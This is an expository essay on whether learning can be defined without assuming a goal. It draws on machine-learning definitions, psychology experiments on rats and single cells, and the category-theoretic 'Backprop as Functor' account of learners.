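# Defining learning without presupposing goals

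## What is a learner, and where do goals enter the usual definitions?

In ordinary speech, learning covers a child picking up words, a rat getting to know a maze, a spam filter adjusting to new kinds of junk mail and a traveller finding out when the last bus leaves. Psychologists, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have all tried to say what these cases have in common. The best-known definitions from computer science say that a system learns when experience makes it better at something. But "better" needs a standard, and standards usually come from somebody who wants something. This raises the question of whether anyone can define learning without assuming a goal and, if not, whose goal it is. Psychologists have often defined learning only as change that experience causes, whether or not it is an improvement. Definitions based on improvement are still the natural place to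 start, because the standard is easiest to see in them.

### A thermostat that learns

An ordinary thermostat does not learn. It switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, and it does this the same way every day. Suppose the tenant wants the room at 20 degrees by seven in the morning, and an engineer adds the ability to work out when to light the furnace. To do this, the thermostat stores a single number, an estimate of how many minutes the furnace needs to warm the room by one degree.

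One morning the estimate is 10 minutes a degree and the room is at 15 degrees, so the device lights the furnace 50 minutes before seven. The room takes 60 minutes to warm up, which is 12 minutes a degree. The device averages the old estimate with the new measurement and stores 11. The next time the room is at 15 degrees, the device will light the furnace 55 minutes before seven.

This device is a learner: a system or algorithm whose state changes in response to data, and whose state fixes how it responds to later inputs. The data are the morning's measurements. The state is the stored number. Each value that the number could take is a hypothesis, one of the candidate descriptions of the data among which a learner chooses or divides its confidence. (The thermostat holds one hypothesis at a time. A Bayesian learner would spread probabilities over all of them, beginning with a prior, the probabilities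 it gives to its hypotheses before it sees data.) The output is the starting time. And the update rule is the function that takes the present state and a new piece of data to the next state. If $k$ is the stored estimate and $r$ the rate just measured, the rule is

$$k_{\text{new}} = \frac{k + r}{2}.$$

The remaining terms all involve numbers that rank things. A loss measures how bad a prediction or output is, given what happened. An engineer might score the thermostat by its squared error, $(r-k)^2$, which was 4 on the morning above. A reward is a number that a system receives after an action, and training pushes a reinforcement learner to increase its total reward over time. For example, the tenant could press a button worth one point whenever the room is warm at seven. Losses and rewards are both kinds of objective, which is any function that a training procedure or a planner tries to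 make large or small. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them, where an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings. Warm at seven might count for 10, warm at eight for 4, and cold all morning for 0.

None of these ranking numbers appears in the averaging rule. One can derive the rule from the squared error, whose slope with respect to $k$ is $-2(r-k)$, because a step of one quarter against that slope moves $k$ to exactly $(k+r)/2$. But an engineer who had never heard of squared error might have written the same rule because averaging seemed sensible, and the description of that identical machine would contain no objective.

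### Where the standard definitions put "better"

Most students of machine learning first meet a definition written by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In *Machine Learning*, Mitchell (1997) says that a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at those tasks, as measured by P, improves with E. The university lesson *Definitions of Machine Learning* still teaches this version. In Mitchell's example of checkers, E might be the games played and P the share of them won. For the thermostat, T is the choice of a starting time, E is the run of mornings, and P might be how close the room comes to 20 degrees at seven.

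"Improves" needs a standard, and P supplies it. Without P, we couldn't tell whether the move from 10 to 11 was an improvement or a decline. "Task" carries a milder assumption, that there is something to do and some way of failing to do it. Only E involves no ranking, since it is just a record of what happened.

The definition leaves open whose measure P is. The program need not contain, represent or pursue P, so Mitchell's definition presupposes a measure that can belong entirely to an observer. If we score the thermostat by fuel burned before seven, the move from 10 to 11 makes it worse, because the furnace now starts five minutes earlier. By this measure, the same program has not learned from the same mornings. Learning in this sense is a relation between a program, its experience, a class of tasks and a measure, so one could not find it by inspecting the program alone.

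Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, offered a looser definition in 1983, which later writers word differently. Doyle (1988), in *On Rationality and Learning*, quotes it as "adaptive" changes that let a system do the same task, or others from the same population, more efficiently and more effectively the next time. In Scott's *Learning* (1983), the change allows the system to "perform better the second time". Melkikh's *Can an Organism Adapt Itself to Unforeseen Circumstances?* uses a textbook version in which the change "improves the solution of a task". Each version depends on a comparison, and even "solution" needs a test of what counts as solving.

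Unlike Mitchell's definition, Simon's names no measure of performance, so it leaves "better" undefined. It also omits experience, so any cause of improvement counts, and Scott objected that this makes the definition far too broad. A man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better next time, but nobody would say that he learns something whenever he changes the blade. Melkikh similarly objects that Simon's definition leaves unclear whether a system learns when a person rebuilds it. Mitchell's definition excludes both cases because it requires the improvement to come with experience.

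Scott's other objection is stronger. He tells readers that he was born on a Tuesday, and they learn this fact even though it is hard to imagine a situation in which anybody could use it. A defender of Simon or Mitchell can answer that the reader has improved at answering the question "On what day was Scott born?" That is true, but one can invent such a question for any stored fact, so the requirement of improvement then excludes very little. Scott adds a case where the use comes later. A visitor to a strange town happens to notice the public library, and a little later a passer-by asks the way there. The visitor learned where the library was on first seeing it, with no task in mind.

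Arthur Samuel's checkers program was one of the early successes of machine learning. According to Scott, learning from games against weak opponents made it worse against strong ones, although it was plainly getting better at beating weak ones. Under Simon's definition, this is both learning and its opposite, on games from a single population. Mitchell's definition at least allows the two classes of game to be specified separately. Scott's explanation is that the numbers the program adjusted amounted to a model of how its opponent plays. The program had learned a model of weak players, and whether that model helped depended on its next opponent.

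Scott therefore left purpose out and called learning "the organization of experience", meaning that a system builds a record of its past dealings with its environment that it can later retrieve and interpret. The computer scientist Ryszard Michalski similarly defined learning as building or changing representations of what one experiences, which Doyle thought was a bad mistake. Doyle argued that most things are not worth memorising, and that storing the shape of the 20,000th tree leaf one sees only clogs the memory. He instead built the agent's preferences into his definition by counting only *rational* changes of mind as learning, where a change is rational if it has the highest expected utility by the agent's own beliefs and preferences. The leaf example does not really support including preferences in the definition, though. Somebody who remembers the leaf's shape has wasted some effort,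 but it would be odd to say that they have not learned what it looks like.

Researchers still disagree about whether a definition of learning needs a goal or a measure of performance. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, holds that learning differs from other changes in a robot or an animal, such as wear and tear, because it improves performance as measured by an objective function, at least on average or in the long run. This is a fair challenge to Scott and anyone else who drops improvement from the definition, since they need another way to distinguish learning from wear. *General Machine Learning* (2026) goes further and makes the evaluator part of what defines a learning system. Yet *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a scheme for assessing how general an artificial system's abilities are, defines learning as acquiring new knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience,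 study or instruction. That definition includes no performance measure, though the word "skills" arguably implies some standard of performance. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) finds the same split across whole sciences. One tradition describes a learner that builds a predictive model from observations, without mentioning a goal, while the other describes a learner that adjusts its actions to reach a particular goal.

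### Three things that "goal" may mean

Much of the confusion comes from the word "goal", which writers use for the system's own goal, the objective used in training, and the standard an observer uses to judge the result. The thermostat has something that could count as a goal in each of these senses.

The device's own goal, if it has one, is a room at 20 degrees by seven. It works towards this by turning the furnace back on when somebody opens a window and the temperature drops. The training objective is the squared error of the estimate, in minutes per degree, and doesn't include whether the room is warm. The success criterion is the standard by which an observer or theorist judges that learning has succeeded. It depends on the observer, since the tenant cares whether the bedroom is warm and the landlord, who pays for the fuel, looks at the bill.

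Suppose that after a month the estimate is almost perfect, the loss is close to zero, and the room reaches 20 degrees on time every day. The heating bill has gone up because the furnace no longer starts too late, as it did in the first weeks. The tenant says the thermostat has learned and the landlord says it has got worse, though they agree on all the facts about the device. If the device is then disconnected from the furnace and only monitors the heating while the tenant works it by hand, it still revises its estimate by the same rule, with the same loss, but it no longer controls anything. A system can evidently have a training objective without having a goal of its own.

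Doyle made similar distinctions in 1988. He considered a procedure from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for learning a concept from examples, and noted that it has a fixed criterion for the right conclusion, which may or may not match the preferences of the agent using it. A designer may reasonably install the procedure even where it ignores the agent's preferences, if the agent will serve the designer's purposes just as well. Doyle also recalls Penelope in the *Odyssey*, who slowed her weaving while her suitors pressed her to admit that her husband was dead. She was producing less cloth per day but doing very well by her own standards.

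Of the three, success criteria are the easiest to understand. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call them performance measures and use them to determine how successful an agent is. The system's own goal is the hardest, and thermostats have long been the test case. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, thought it was sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, if done conservatively. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares the length of a mechanical description of a system with the length of one based on goals. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone more easily than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish would not explain why the path is a parabola. For the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves, a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. The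 thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take this further. Even a broken thermostat, stuck on an output that always sets the room to 20 degrees, fits the description of a system whose goal is 20 degrees, so some further principle is needed to pick out meaningful goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measurement only shows how well some formal model fits the system. If both papers are right, the thermostat's own goal depends partly on how one chooses to describe it. Their argument doesn't affect the squared error that the engineer used or the landlord's fuel bill.

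### Four questions

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, care whether learning can be defined without goals because their theories often treat an agent's beliefs and goals as separate parts. If learning requires an objective, or if what a system learns cannot be separated from what it pursues, those theories describe only some agents.

The most basic question is whether we can define learning without an objective. The averaging rule suggests that we can at least write down a learner without mentioning an objective, and *Learning Beyond Optimization* (2026) proposes a framework for learning with no explicit objective. Gershman would reply that a rule for changing a number does not by itself count as a rule for learning.

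The orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes two forms of this independence. Separation in design, which Millidge calls orthogonality in design, means that one method can be used to build a system for any objective. Separation in use, which Millidge calls orthogonality at runtime, means that a single finished system can be given any new objective while it operates, without learning again. A commenter on the post objected that separation in design had always been the core of the thesis. That seems right, and it makes the distinction more useful, because evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

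Two thermostats show the difference. The one described so far stores a warming rate of 11 minutes per degree, which serves as a very small world model, the part of a system that predicts what follows from a situation or an action. If the tenant decides that 18 degrees is enough and the room is at 15, the device multiplies three degrees by 11 minutes and starts the furnace 33 minutes ahead, without learning anything new. A second thermostat doesn't estimate a warming rate. It tries different starting times, collects a point whenever the tenant presses the button, and keeps the time that has earned the most points for each temperature at dawn. By spring it has a table, with an entry of 55 minutes for a room at 15 degrees. This table doesn't work for a target of 18. An engineer who knew the old target could calculate the warming rate from the table, but the device can't, so it must start collecting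 points again. The same method would have produced a good table for 18 degrees if the tenant had wanted that from the beginning, so the second thermostat has separation in design but not in use. Millidge makes the same contrast between systems that plan with a world model and systems that learn their actions directly from reward, and argues that the planners' flexibility has a downside.

The last question is whether an observer can distinguish what a system has learned from its goal. A landlord might know only that the furnace starts 55 minutes before seven whenever the room is at 15 degrees. The device could be estimating 11 minutes per degree and aiming for 20 degrees, or estimating 13.75 minutes per degree and aiming for 19, because both give 55 minutes. A colder morning would separate the two, since from 10 degrees the first device would start 110 minutes ahead and the second about 124.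 But the landlord can draw that conclusion only by assuming that the device multiplies a rate by a number of degrees, which the starting times alone do not establish.

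## Can learning be defined as change caused by experience, with no mention of improvement?

Mitchell's definition needs a measure of performance because it requires the program to improve. Removing that requirement leaves a system that changes because of its experience, and psychologists have used definitions of roughly this kind for decades. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collects more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning. Only about a fifth require the learner to get better at something or become better adapted to its surroundings. The requirement is most common in machine learning, where three of the six definitions require improvement and a fourth includes it as an alternative to acquiring knowledge. A typical definition in the other fields is "a change in state due to experience",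 from Sara Shettleworth's textbook on animal cognition.

Learning can be defined as change caused by experience, with no mention of improvement, but it is less clear that this definition picks out the right cases. Someone who sprains an ankle walks more slowly afterwards because of that experience, but they have not learned to walk slowly.

### Behaviour and regularities

In 2013, the psychologists Jan De Houwer, Dermot Barnes-Holmes and Agnes Moors defined learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. This definition is functional, meaning that it treats learning as an effect of the environment on behaviour and does not specify what happens inside the organism.

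Behaviour covers any response that somebody could observe, from pressing a lever to salivating to electrical activity in the brain. Conscious thoughts count too, though only the organism can observe them. Unconscious processing and the organism's physical build do not count.

A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as a tone that sounds twice, a light and some food that appear together once, or a lever press that brings food. De Houwer and his co-authors need this component to rule out responses like jumping at a sudden loud bang. The jump is a change in behaviour caused by experience, but nobody would call it learning. The definition excludes it because a single bang is not a regularity. If the person then avoids the alley where they heard the bang, that counts as learning, because the cause is the bang together with the alley.

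The causal link means only that the behaviour depends on the regularity, as a dependent variable in an experiment depends on an independent one. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and they lose this reflex as they grow. Losing it is learning if the reflex fades because the palm has been touched so often, but not if brain development would have removed it anyway. An experimenter could in principle find out by varying how often the palm is touched and keeping everything else the same.

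De Houwer and his co-authors describe learning as "ontogenetic adaptation", by which they mean that an individual adjusts to its environment during its lifetime, much as a species does over generations. A regularity in the environment has to cause the change, but they explicitly deny that the change has to improve how the organism gets on with its environment. For example, a child who sees an adult recoil from a harmless animal and becomes afraid of it has learned to fear the animal, even though the child is no better off.

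Their definition still has a role for an observer, because they treat every claim that learning has occurred as someone's hypothesis about what caused a change. The observer only has to judge the cause. The tenant and the landlord could agree that a run of cold mornings changed the thermostat's starting time without agreeing on whether the change was good.

### Rats that learn before they show it

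The best-known difficulty for definitions based on behaviour comes from an experiment that Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze over 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11.

Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary of the data, reports that the rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors, while the rats that never got any improved only a little. The third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so the food could not have guided their route until day 12, when they improved dramatically. Ormrod (2008) adds that once these rats were getting food, they did even better than the rats that had been getting it all along. They had apparently learned the layout during the ten days without food, which is why psychologists call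 this latent learning.

If learning is a change in behaviour, it's hard to say when these rats learned the maze, because most of the change came on day 12 but most of the experience that caused it came earlier.

However, the rats' behaviour did change somewhat in the first ten days, since even the unfed groups made fewer errors. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised the common claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that rats learn without reinforcement (a consequence, such as food, that makes a behaviour more frequent). For example, leaving the maze might itself be a reward for a rat. Jensen also rejected the claim that behavioural theories could not explain the results. These objections matter a great deal for theories of what drives learning but less for its definition, because even if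 there was a hidden reward, most of the effect of the rats' experience still came later.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, a modelling paper, describes an experiment in which Karn and Munn varied how rats were first exposed to a maze. One group explored it for five days, with each trial ending at the empty place where food would later be. Two other groups got used to confinement without explicitly exploring the maze, and a fourth went straight to learning with a reward. The type of early exposure had a significant effect on how the rats later learned with a reward. This is the kind of comparison needed to apply De Houwer's definition, because the experimenters changed a regularity and looked for a later change in behaviour.

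De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors reply that latent learning fits their definition, because a cause, as they use the term, can have a delayed effect. In their example, a well-fed animal that gets food by pressing a lever may not press more often that day, but may do so once it is hungry. The link between lever and food caused the later pressing, and hunger determined when the effect appeared. Only a mechanistic explanation requires a cause that is still present just before the behaviour changes.

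This works for the rats that eventually got food, but less well for the rats that never did. De Houwer and his co-authors hold that one can say learning has taken place only after observing a change in behaviour at least once. That is a sensible rule of evidence. But if learning *is* the change in behaviour, then the never-fed rats learned very little, although they spent the same ten days in the same maze as the rats that later ran it well. What a rat learned on day 3 would depend on whether somebody brought food on day 11. The same problem arises for Scott's visitor who notices the library, if no passer-by ever asks the way.

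Latent learning experiments also show that improvement is judged against a goal. Researchers score these mazes by counting errors, such as turns into dead ends, but such a turn is a mistake only if the rat is trying to reach the other end. An unfed rat that is looking around can find out where a dead end is by entering it. For the third group's first ten days, the criterion for success was the experimenters' own, and the rats seem to have adopted something like it once there was food.

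### Changes inside the learner

The natural remedy is to define learning as a change inside the learner. Definitions of this kind are called structural, or mechanistic if they refer to the mechanism that produces behaviour. Barron and colleagues say that most theorists already share such a concept, in which learning is a structured updating of a system's properties based on processing new information. They add that learning is not a change in behaviour, though such a change can be good evidence for it. By this definition, both groups of unfed rats learned the maze in the first ten days, and the thermostat learned when it kept revising its estimate after somebody disconnected it from the furnace.

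De Houwer and his co-authors object that nobody knows exactly what changes inside an organism when it learns, so researchers have to use behaviour as a stand-in for that change. They illustrate the danger with the history of classical conditioning, in which an animal responds differently to one stimulus because that stimulus has accompanied another, as when a dog salivates at a light that has often come before food. Until the early 1970s many psychologists equated conditioning with one mechanism, the unconscious formation of links between stimuli and responses. Experiments then found very little evidence that people become conditioned when they are unaware of how the events are related. In 1974 William Brewer concluded that there was no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans, and many psychologists lost interest in it. They had treated evidence against one explanation of conditioning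 as evidence against conditioning itself, even though people did respond differently after the pairings.

This is a strong argument against building a particular mechanism into the definition, but a weaker one against Barron and colleagues, who name no mechanism and say that learning could happen in a machine or a reflex arc. The episode also suggests that a definition should leave open whether learning requires awareness. How much people can learn without awareness is a question for experiments, and De Houwer's definition allows for any answer, because it counts a change as learning even if the organism can't detect it, as long as an outside observer can.

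Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning: One definition to rule them all?*, try to combine the two approaches. They define learning as a system's processing of information from its environment, where the processing changes the system's properties in a way that alters both what the system could do and how it reacts to that information.

The phrase "processing of information" defines learning as a process rather than an ability or a result. It also excludes injuries such as a broken leg, which changes what a person can do, but not through the processing of information.

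The phrase "from its environment" excludes maturation and ageing to the extent that they follow a genetic programme. The clause about information would not exclude them on its own, because Lövdén and colleagues think that gene expression during growth surely involves some kind of information processing. They still count as learning any growth that depends on outside input, such as the development of senses that need stimulation at the right age.

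"Change of system properties" requires something inside the system to be different afterwards, such as the connections in a brain, the weights in a neural network or the thermostat's stored number.

"Behavioral potential" means the range of things the system could do. Lövdén and colleagues include it to cover what they call behavioural silence, when a system has stored something but doesn't yet act on it. By day 10, the unfed rats could already have run efficiently to food, whether or not they were ever going to be given any.

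The last clause, "reactions to this information", excludes the direct effects of hormones. A hormone may make an animal restless, but this effect is not learning. Lövdén and colleagues say that if the animal later reacts differently to the same dose, most people would call the new reaction learned. Similarly, a person who reads that Paris is the capital of France reacts differently on reading it again. Barron and colleagues required the information to be new. Lövdén and colleagues reject this requirement because a system can keep learning from repetitions. But their own clause may be too broad. After months of heavy drinking, a liver breaks down alcohol faster and so reacts differently to the next drink, but few people would say that it has learned.

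Lövdén and colleagues also avoid the word "experience", which appears in most of the older definitions, because they think it suggests awareness. They point out that learning can happen without awareness, and that few people would accept that computers experience anything. Barron and colleagues keep the word but use it to mean a source of information, which presupposes no mental events. The two positions differ very little in practice, and both depend heavily on the concept of information.

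### Can a single cell learn?

Single cells are a good test because they have no nervous system and few people think they have much awareness. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) re-examined a century of experiments that most biologists had dismissed. They define learning broadly as a persistent and *adaptive* modification of behaviour as a function of experience, so their definition includes improvement.

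In the early twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings repeatedly irritated *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled pond organism. It responded in a series of ways, including bending away, contracting and finally detaching itself. Jennings took care to rule out fatigue, and argued that the organism reacted more effectively after experience than before. A later attempt to reproduce the result failed, but it used a different species. In 2019 a team that included one of the review's authors confirmed Jennings's observations in *S. roeseli*.

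In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber made the bolder claim that *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, could be conditioned like Pavlov's dogs. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a dish of the cells for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third training trial she coated it with the bacteria they eat. Afterward, more of the trained cells clung to a clean wire than before training, and more than in an untrained group. Cells exposed only to the bare wire showed no such change. In later work the effect lasted up to 12 hours.

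Donald Jensen, a psychologist who also studied *Paramecium* (not the Jensen who reviewed the textbooks), thought that the training had changed the dish rather than the cells. He found many bacteria near the wire after training, so the cells might just have been gathering where the food was. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the dish between trials, and that Jensen had used bacterial concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers. Katz and Deterline then reproduced Gelber's result, but found that it disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously after training.

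Gershman and colleagues nevertheless find Gelber's experiments convincing. They suggest that the stirring taught the cells that food no longer went with the wire. This is possible, but one bout of stirring gave the cells little chance to learn that. James McConnell objected more simply that nobody had checked what vigorous stirring does to a *Paramecium*. Shaking might stop even a well-trained rat from running its maze. A 1979 experiment by Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid avoids the problem of leftover food, because the cells learned to avoid a vibration. When the vibration and the unpleasant stimulus came independently of each other, the cells did not learn. Other experiments with heat or shock have given inconsistent results, so the evidence for conditioning in single cells is good but not conclusive.

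The dispute between Gelber and Jensen also shows a weakness in the functional definition. Suppose Jensen was right, and the cells clung to the wire more because food had built up around it when Gelber repeatedly presented the two together. Then a regularity in the environment changed the cells' behaviour, which sounds like learning, even though the cells themselves had not changed. De Houwer could reply that a proper test holds the rest of the environment constant, so the dish must contain no extra bacteria. That is the right experiment, but its purpose is to find out whether the cells have changed, which Lövdén's definition explicitly requires.

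Both sides accepted that the cells clung to the wire more often. They disagreed about why, and improvement played no part in the argument. In Gelber's test, the learned response did the cells no good, since a clean wire has no food on it. Someone who wants "adaptive" in the definition can reply that clinging to wires had benefited the cells during training, or that a cell which follows such signals does well on average. Either reply is reasonable, but it requires choosing a period or a set of environments to average over, and Gelber's results don't depend on that choice.

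### Materials, wear and tear

Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, argue that scientists apply the word "learning" inconsistently. When an animal's responses come to depend on the history of its inputs, scientists call it learning, but when a slime mould does something quantitatively indistinguishable, they call it adaptation. They treat similar behaviour in materials as a different subject. Rouleau and Levin's examples include networks of tiny wires that behave like synapses, and hysteresis, in which a material's response depends on its past as well as its present input. A piece of iron, for example, can stay magnetised after the magnet is removed.

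They are right that learning should not be defined as requiring neurons. But similar responses are weak evidence of the same underlying process, as the argument over Gelber's wire shows.

De Houwer has since widened the functional definition as well. In work with Sean Hughes he replaced "organism" with "system", and the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* reports that schools of fish, robots and even genes can learn by the new version. This version seems to include paper clips too. Bending a clip back and forth several times hardens the metal, so the clip responds differently to the next push. The repeated bending is a regularity, and it has changed how the clip responds to a stimulus. Fatigue counts as learning even under the 2013 definition, since lifting a box fifty times is a regularity and slows down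 the fifty-first lift. The definition does not separate fatigue from habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus. Experimenters can usually tell them apart by trying a new stimulus, because a tired animal will respond weakly to that as well.

So a definition by behaviour and regularity alone counts too many changes as learning. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman used improvement to tell learning apart from wear and tear, but improvement does not reliably separate them. After a week of use, a robot with stiff new joints may reach for objects more accurately because wear has loosened the joints. Gershman could answer that wear makes robots worse in the long run. But if the owner scraps this robot after a month, wear will only ever have improved it, and it would be strange if the date of scrapping decided whether it had learned. Requiring improvement also excludes some cases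 of learning, such as the child coming to fear a harmless animal.

The clause about information does better. Suppose a second robot also becomes more accurate, because it measures how far it misses and stores a correction. If it had been missing to the left instead of the right, it would have stored a different correction, whereas the first robot's joints would have loosened in much the same way wherever its hand had landed. This seems to be the difference that matters, and it doesn't depend on improvement. A robot with a faulty camera would store a correction that made its aim worse, but it would still have learned that correction from the camera's data.

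Lövdén and colleagues admit that the term "information" raises difficult problems, and they leave each discipline to define it more precisely. Until that happens, it is unclear whether bending the paper clip counts as learning under their definition, since the clip's shape depends on which way somebody bent it.

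## What are the parts of a learning algorithm, and is the objective one of them?

The definitions from psychology describe what has to happen for something to learn, but they don't divide the learner into parts. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) do this in *Backprop as Functor* for supervised learning, where a system learns from examples of inputs paired with the correct outputs. They use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, because they wanted to know what it takes to join two learners into one. Their list of parts does not include an objective.

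### Four parts

In their definition, a learner from a set $A$ of inputs to a set $B$ of outputs is a set $P$ together with three functions:

$$I: P\times A\to B,\qquad U: P\times A\times B\to P,\qquad r: P\times A\times B\to A.$$

The set $P$ contains the possible values of the learner's parameters. The implementation $I$ takes a parameter and an input and returns an output. The update $U$ takes the current parameter and a training example $(a,b)$ and returns the next parameter. The request $r$ takes the same parameter and example and returns an input.

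Suppose a program predicts the price of apples from their weight. Its parameter $p$ is a price per kilo, and its prediction for $a$ kilos is $I(p,a)=pa$. It starts with $p=1$ and then receives an example in which 2 kilos cost 3 euros, where it would have predicted 2 euros. The programmer has chosen to score predictions by half the squared error, $\tfrac12(pa-b)^2$, and to change $p$ by gradient descent, which means taking a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The slope of the error with respect to $p$ is $a(pa-b)=-2$, so with a step size of 0.1,

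$$U(1,2,3)=1-0.1\times(-2)=1.2.$$

The program would now predict 2.40 euros, which is closer to 3. The request uses the slope with respect to the input instead:

$$r(1,2,3)=a-p(pa-b)=2-1\times(2-3)=3.$$

The old estimate of 1 euro per kilo would have given the right price for a weight of three kilos. The match is exact only because $p$ is 1. Similarly, if a learner classifies images and the correct output is "cat", the request is a more cat-like version of the image.

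A learner working alone doesn't need the request. As Fong and colleagues point out, it needs only some functions to search over and a rule for updating its parameter. The request matters when one learner's output is another's input. Suppose a program predicts the price of apples from the number of bags bought. A first learner predicts kilos from bags, a second predicts euros from kilos, and both start with a parameter of 1. Two bags actually cost 3 euros. The second learner can train on the predicted 2 kilos and the actual 3 euros, but the first needs a target weight to train on, and nobody weighed the bags. The second learner's request supplies a target of 3 kilos. The first learner then moves from 1 to 1.2 kilos per bag, the second moves from 1 to 1.2 euros per kilo, and together they predict 2.88 euros.

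### Where the objective comes in

The programmer needed an error function and a step size to write this particular $U$, but neither is part of the definition. Fong and colleagues say that an update hopefully brings the output closer to the correct one, "though this is not a requirement", and that in practice it often doesn't.

The error function appears in their main theorem instead. Fix a step size $\varepsilon>0$ and a differentiable error function $e(x,y)$, which scores a prediction $x$ against a correct output $y$. If the error function meets a condition explained below, there is a functor

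$$L_{\varepsilon,e}:\mathbf{Para}\to\mathbf{Learn}.$$

A functor is a translation from one category to another that respects the way things combine. **Para** contains the differentiable parametrised functions, such as $pa$, whose outputs change smoothly with their parameters and inputs, and **Learn** contains the learners. The functor takes each function $I$ to the learner $(P,I,U_I,r_I)$, where

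$$U_I=p-\varepsilon\nabla_p E_I,\qquad r_I=f_a(\nabla_a E_I).$$

Here $E_I$ is the total error on the example $(a,b)$ when the parameter is $p$, calculated by summing $e$ over the components of the output. $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters or the inputs, and $f_a$ converts gradients back into values that the learner can request.

Gradient descent turns any differentiable parametrised function into a learner. Turning two functions into learners and then joining the learners gives the same result as joining the functions first and applying gradient descent to the whole. For the apples, the error of the joined function is $\tfrac12(pqa-c)^2$, where $p$ is kilos per bag, $q$ is euros per kilo, $a$ is the number of bags and $c$ is the actual price. Its slope with respect to each parameter is $-2$, so both parameters move to 1.2, as they did when each learner trained separately.

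So the programmer supplies the objective to a method for making learners. The same method gives a different learner for a different $e$, so the design separates the objective from the method, though only in a limited way. The finished learner contains no separate record of $e$, and one can't always work out $e$ from it. For example, doubling the error function and halving the step size leaves the update and request unchanged.

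The theorem covers only some objectives, though. For each prediction $x_0$, the derivative $\frac{\partial e}{\partial x}(x_0,y)$ must be invertible as a function of $y$, so every slope must correspond to exactly one correct output. Learners in a chain need this because each one must convert the slope it calculates into a target for the learner before it. With half the squared error, the derivative is $x_0-y$, so if the prediction is 2 and the slope is $-1$, the target must be 3.

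Absolute error, $|x-y|$, fails the condition. Its slope is $-1$ whenever the prediction is too low, so at a prediction of 2, targets of 3 and 300 can't be distinguished by slope. It also has no slope when the prediction is exactly right. This is an obstacle to chaining learners by the theorem's formula, but a single program that used absolute error could still learn. In the apples example, its update would also move $p$ to $1-0.1\times2\times(-1)=1.2$.

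Cross entropy, a common error function for classifiers, fails too, because its derivative is undefined when a prediction is exactly 0 or 1. Fong and colleagues show that the method still works if predictions stay strictly between those values. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, later gave an account that includes a form of cross entropy. Their version passes changes backwards rather than corrected inputs, so it doesn't need to recover a target from a slope. They also make the loss a separate component alongside the model, the learning rate and the optimiser (the procedure that turns slopes into parameter changes), and each can vary independently.

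### Learners that get worse

If we reverse the sign of the apple program's update, it steps in the direction that *raises* the error fastest. Then $p$ goes from 1 to 0.8, and the predicted price drops to 1.60 euros. If the program keeps receiving the same example, the distance between $p$ and the true price of 1.50 euros per kilo grows by 40% each time. But the reversed program still meets the definition, because it consists of a set and three functions of the right types.

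The theorem even produces the reversed update, which is gradient descent on $-\tfrac12(x-y)^2$, whose derivative $y-x$ is invertible in $y$. The request is still 3 kilos, because the two changes of sign cancel. The theorem also allows any positive step size. With a step size of 1, the original program overshoots from 1 to 3 euros per kilo and then predicts 6 euros for 2 kilos. Fong and colleagues mention the "rather strange" error function $e(x,y)=xy$, which meets the condition too. With that error, each update in the apple example subtracts 0.6 from $p$, whatever $p$ is.

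Other learners have no objective. For instance, a program could treat its two parameters as a point in the plane and rotate that point a few degrees around the origin with each example. This can't be gradient descent on a fixed function, because the function would have to decrease all the way around a circle yet return to its original value at the starting point. The definition also includes $U(p,a,b)=p$, a learner that never changes. Fong and Johnson (2019) write in *Lenses and Learners* that learners "are not required to obey any axioms", though some are more useful than others.

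Fong and colleagues showed that one can define the parts of a learner without an objective, but their definition doesn't distinguish learning from arbitrary change, or even from no change. That was enough for their purpose, which was to describe how learning algorithms combine, but a definition of learning has to include something more.

One could at least require the new parameter to depend on the example. This excludes the learner that never changes and the one that turns in a circle, but not the reversed apple program. Perhaps that program shouldn't be excluded, because someone who knows its rule, its starting value and the weight of the apples can work out from $p=0.8$ that they cost 3 euros. The program has kept the information but uses it badly, so calling 0.8 a wrong estimate assumes a particular way of interpreting the stored number.

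### Attempts without a reward

Xiong (2016), in *Discussion on Mechanical Learning and Learning Machine*, adds only that requirement. A device learns if data change how it turns inputs into outputs. Yet two sections later Xiong describes the same idea as a system that "improves" its processing, which shows how easy it is to reintroduce the standard by accident.

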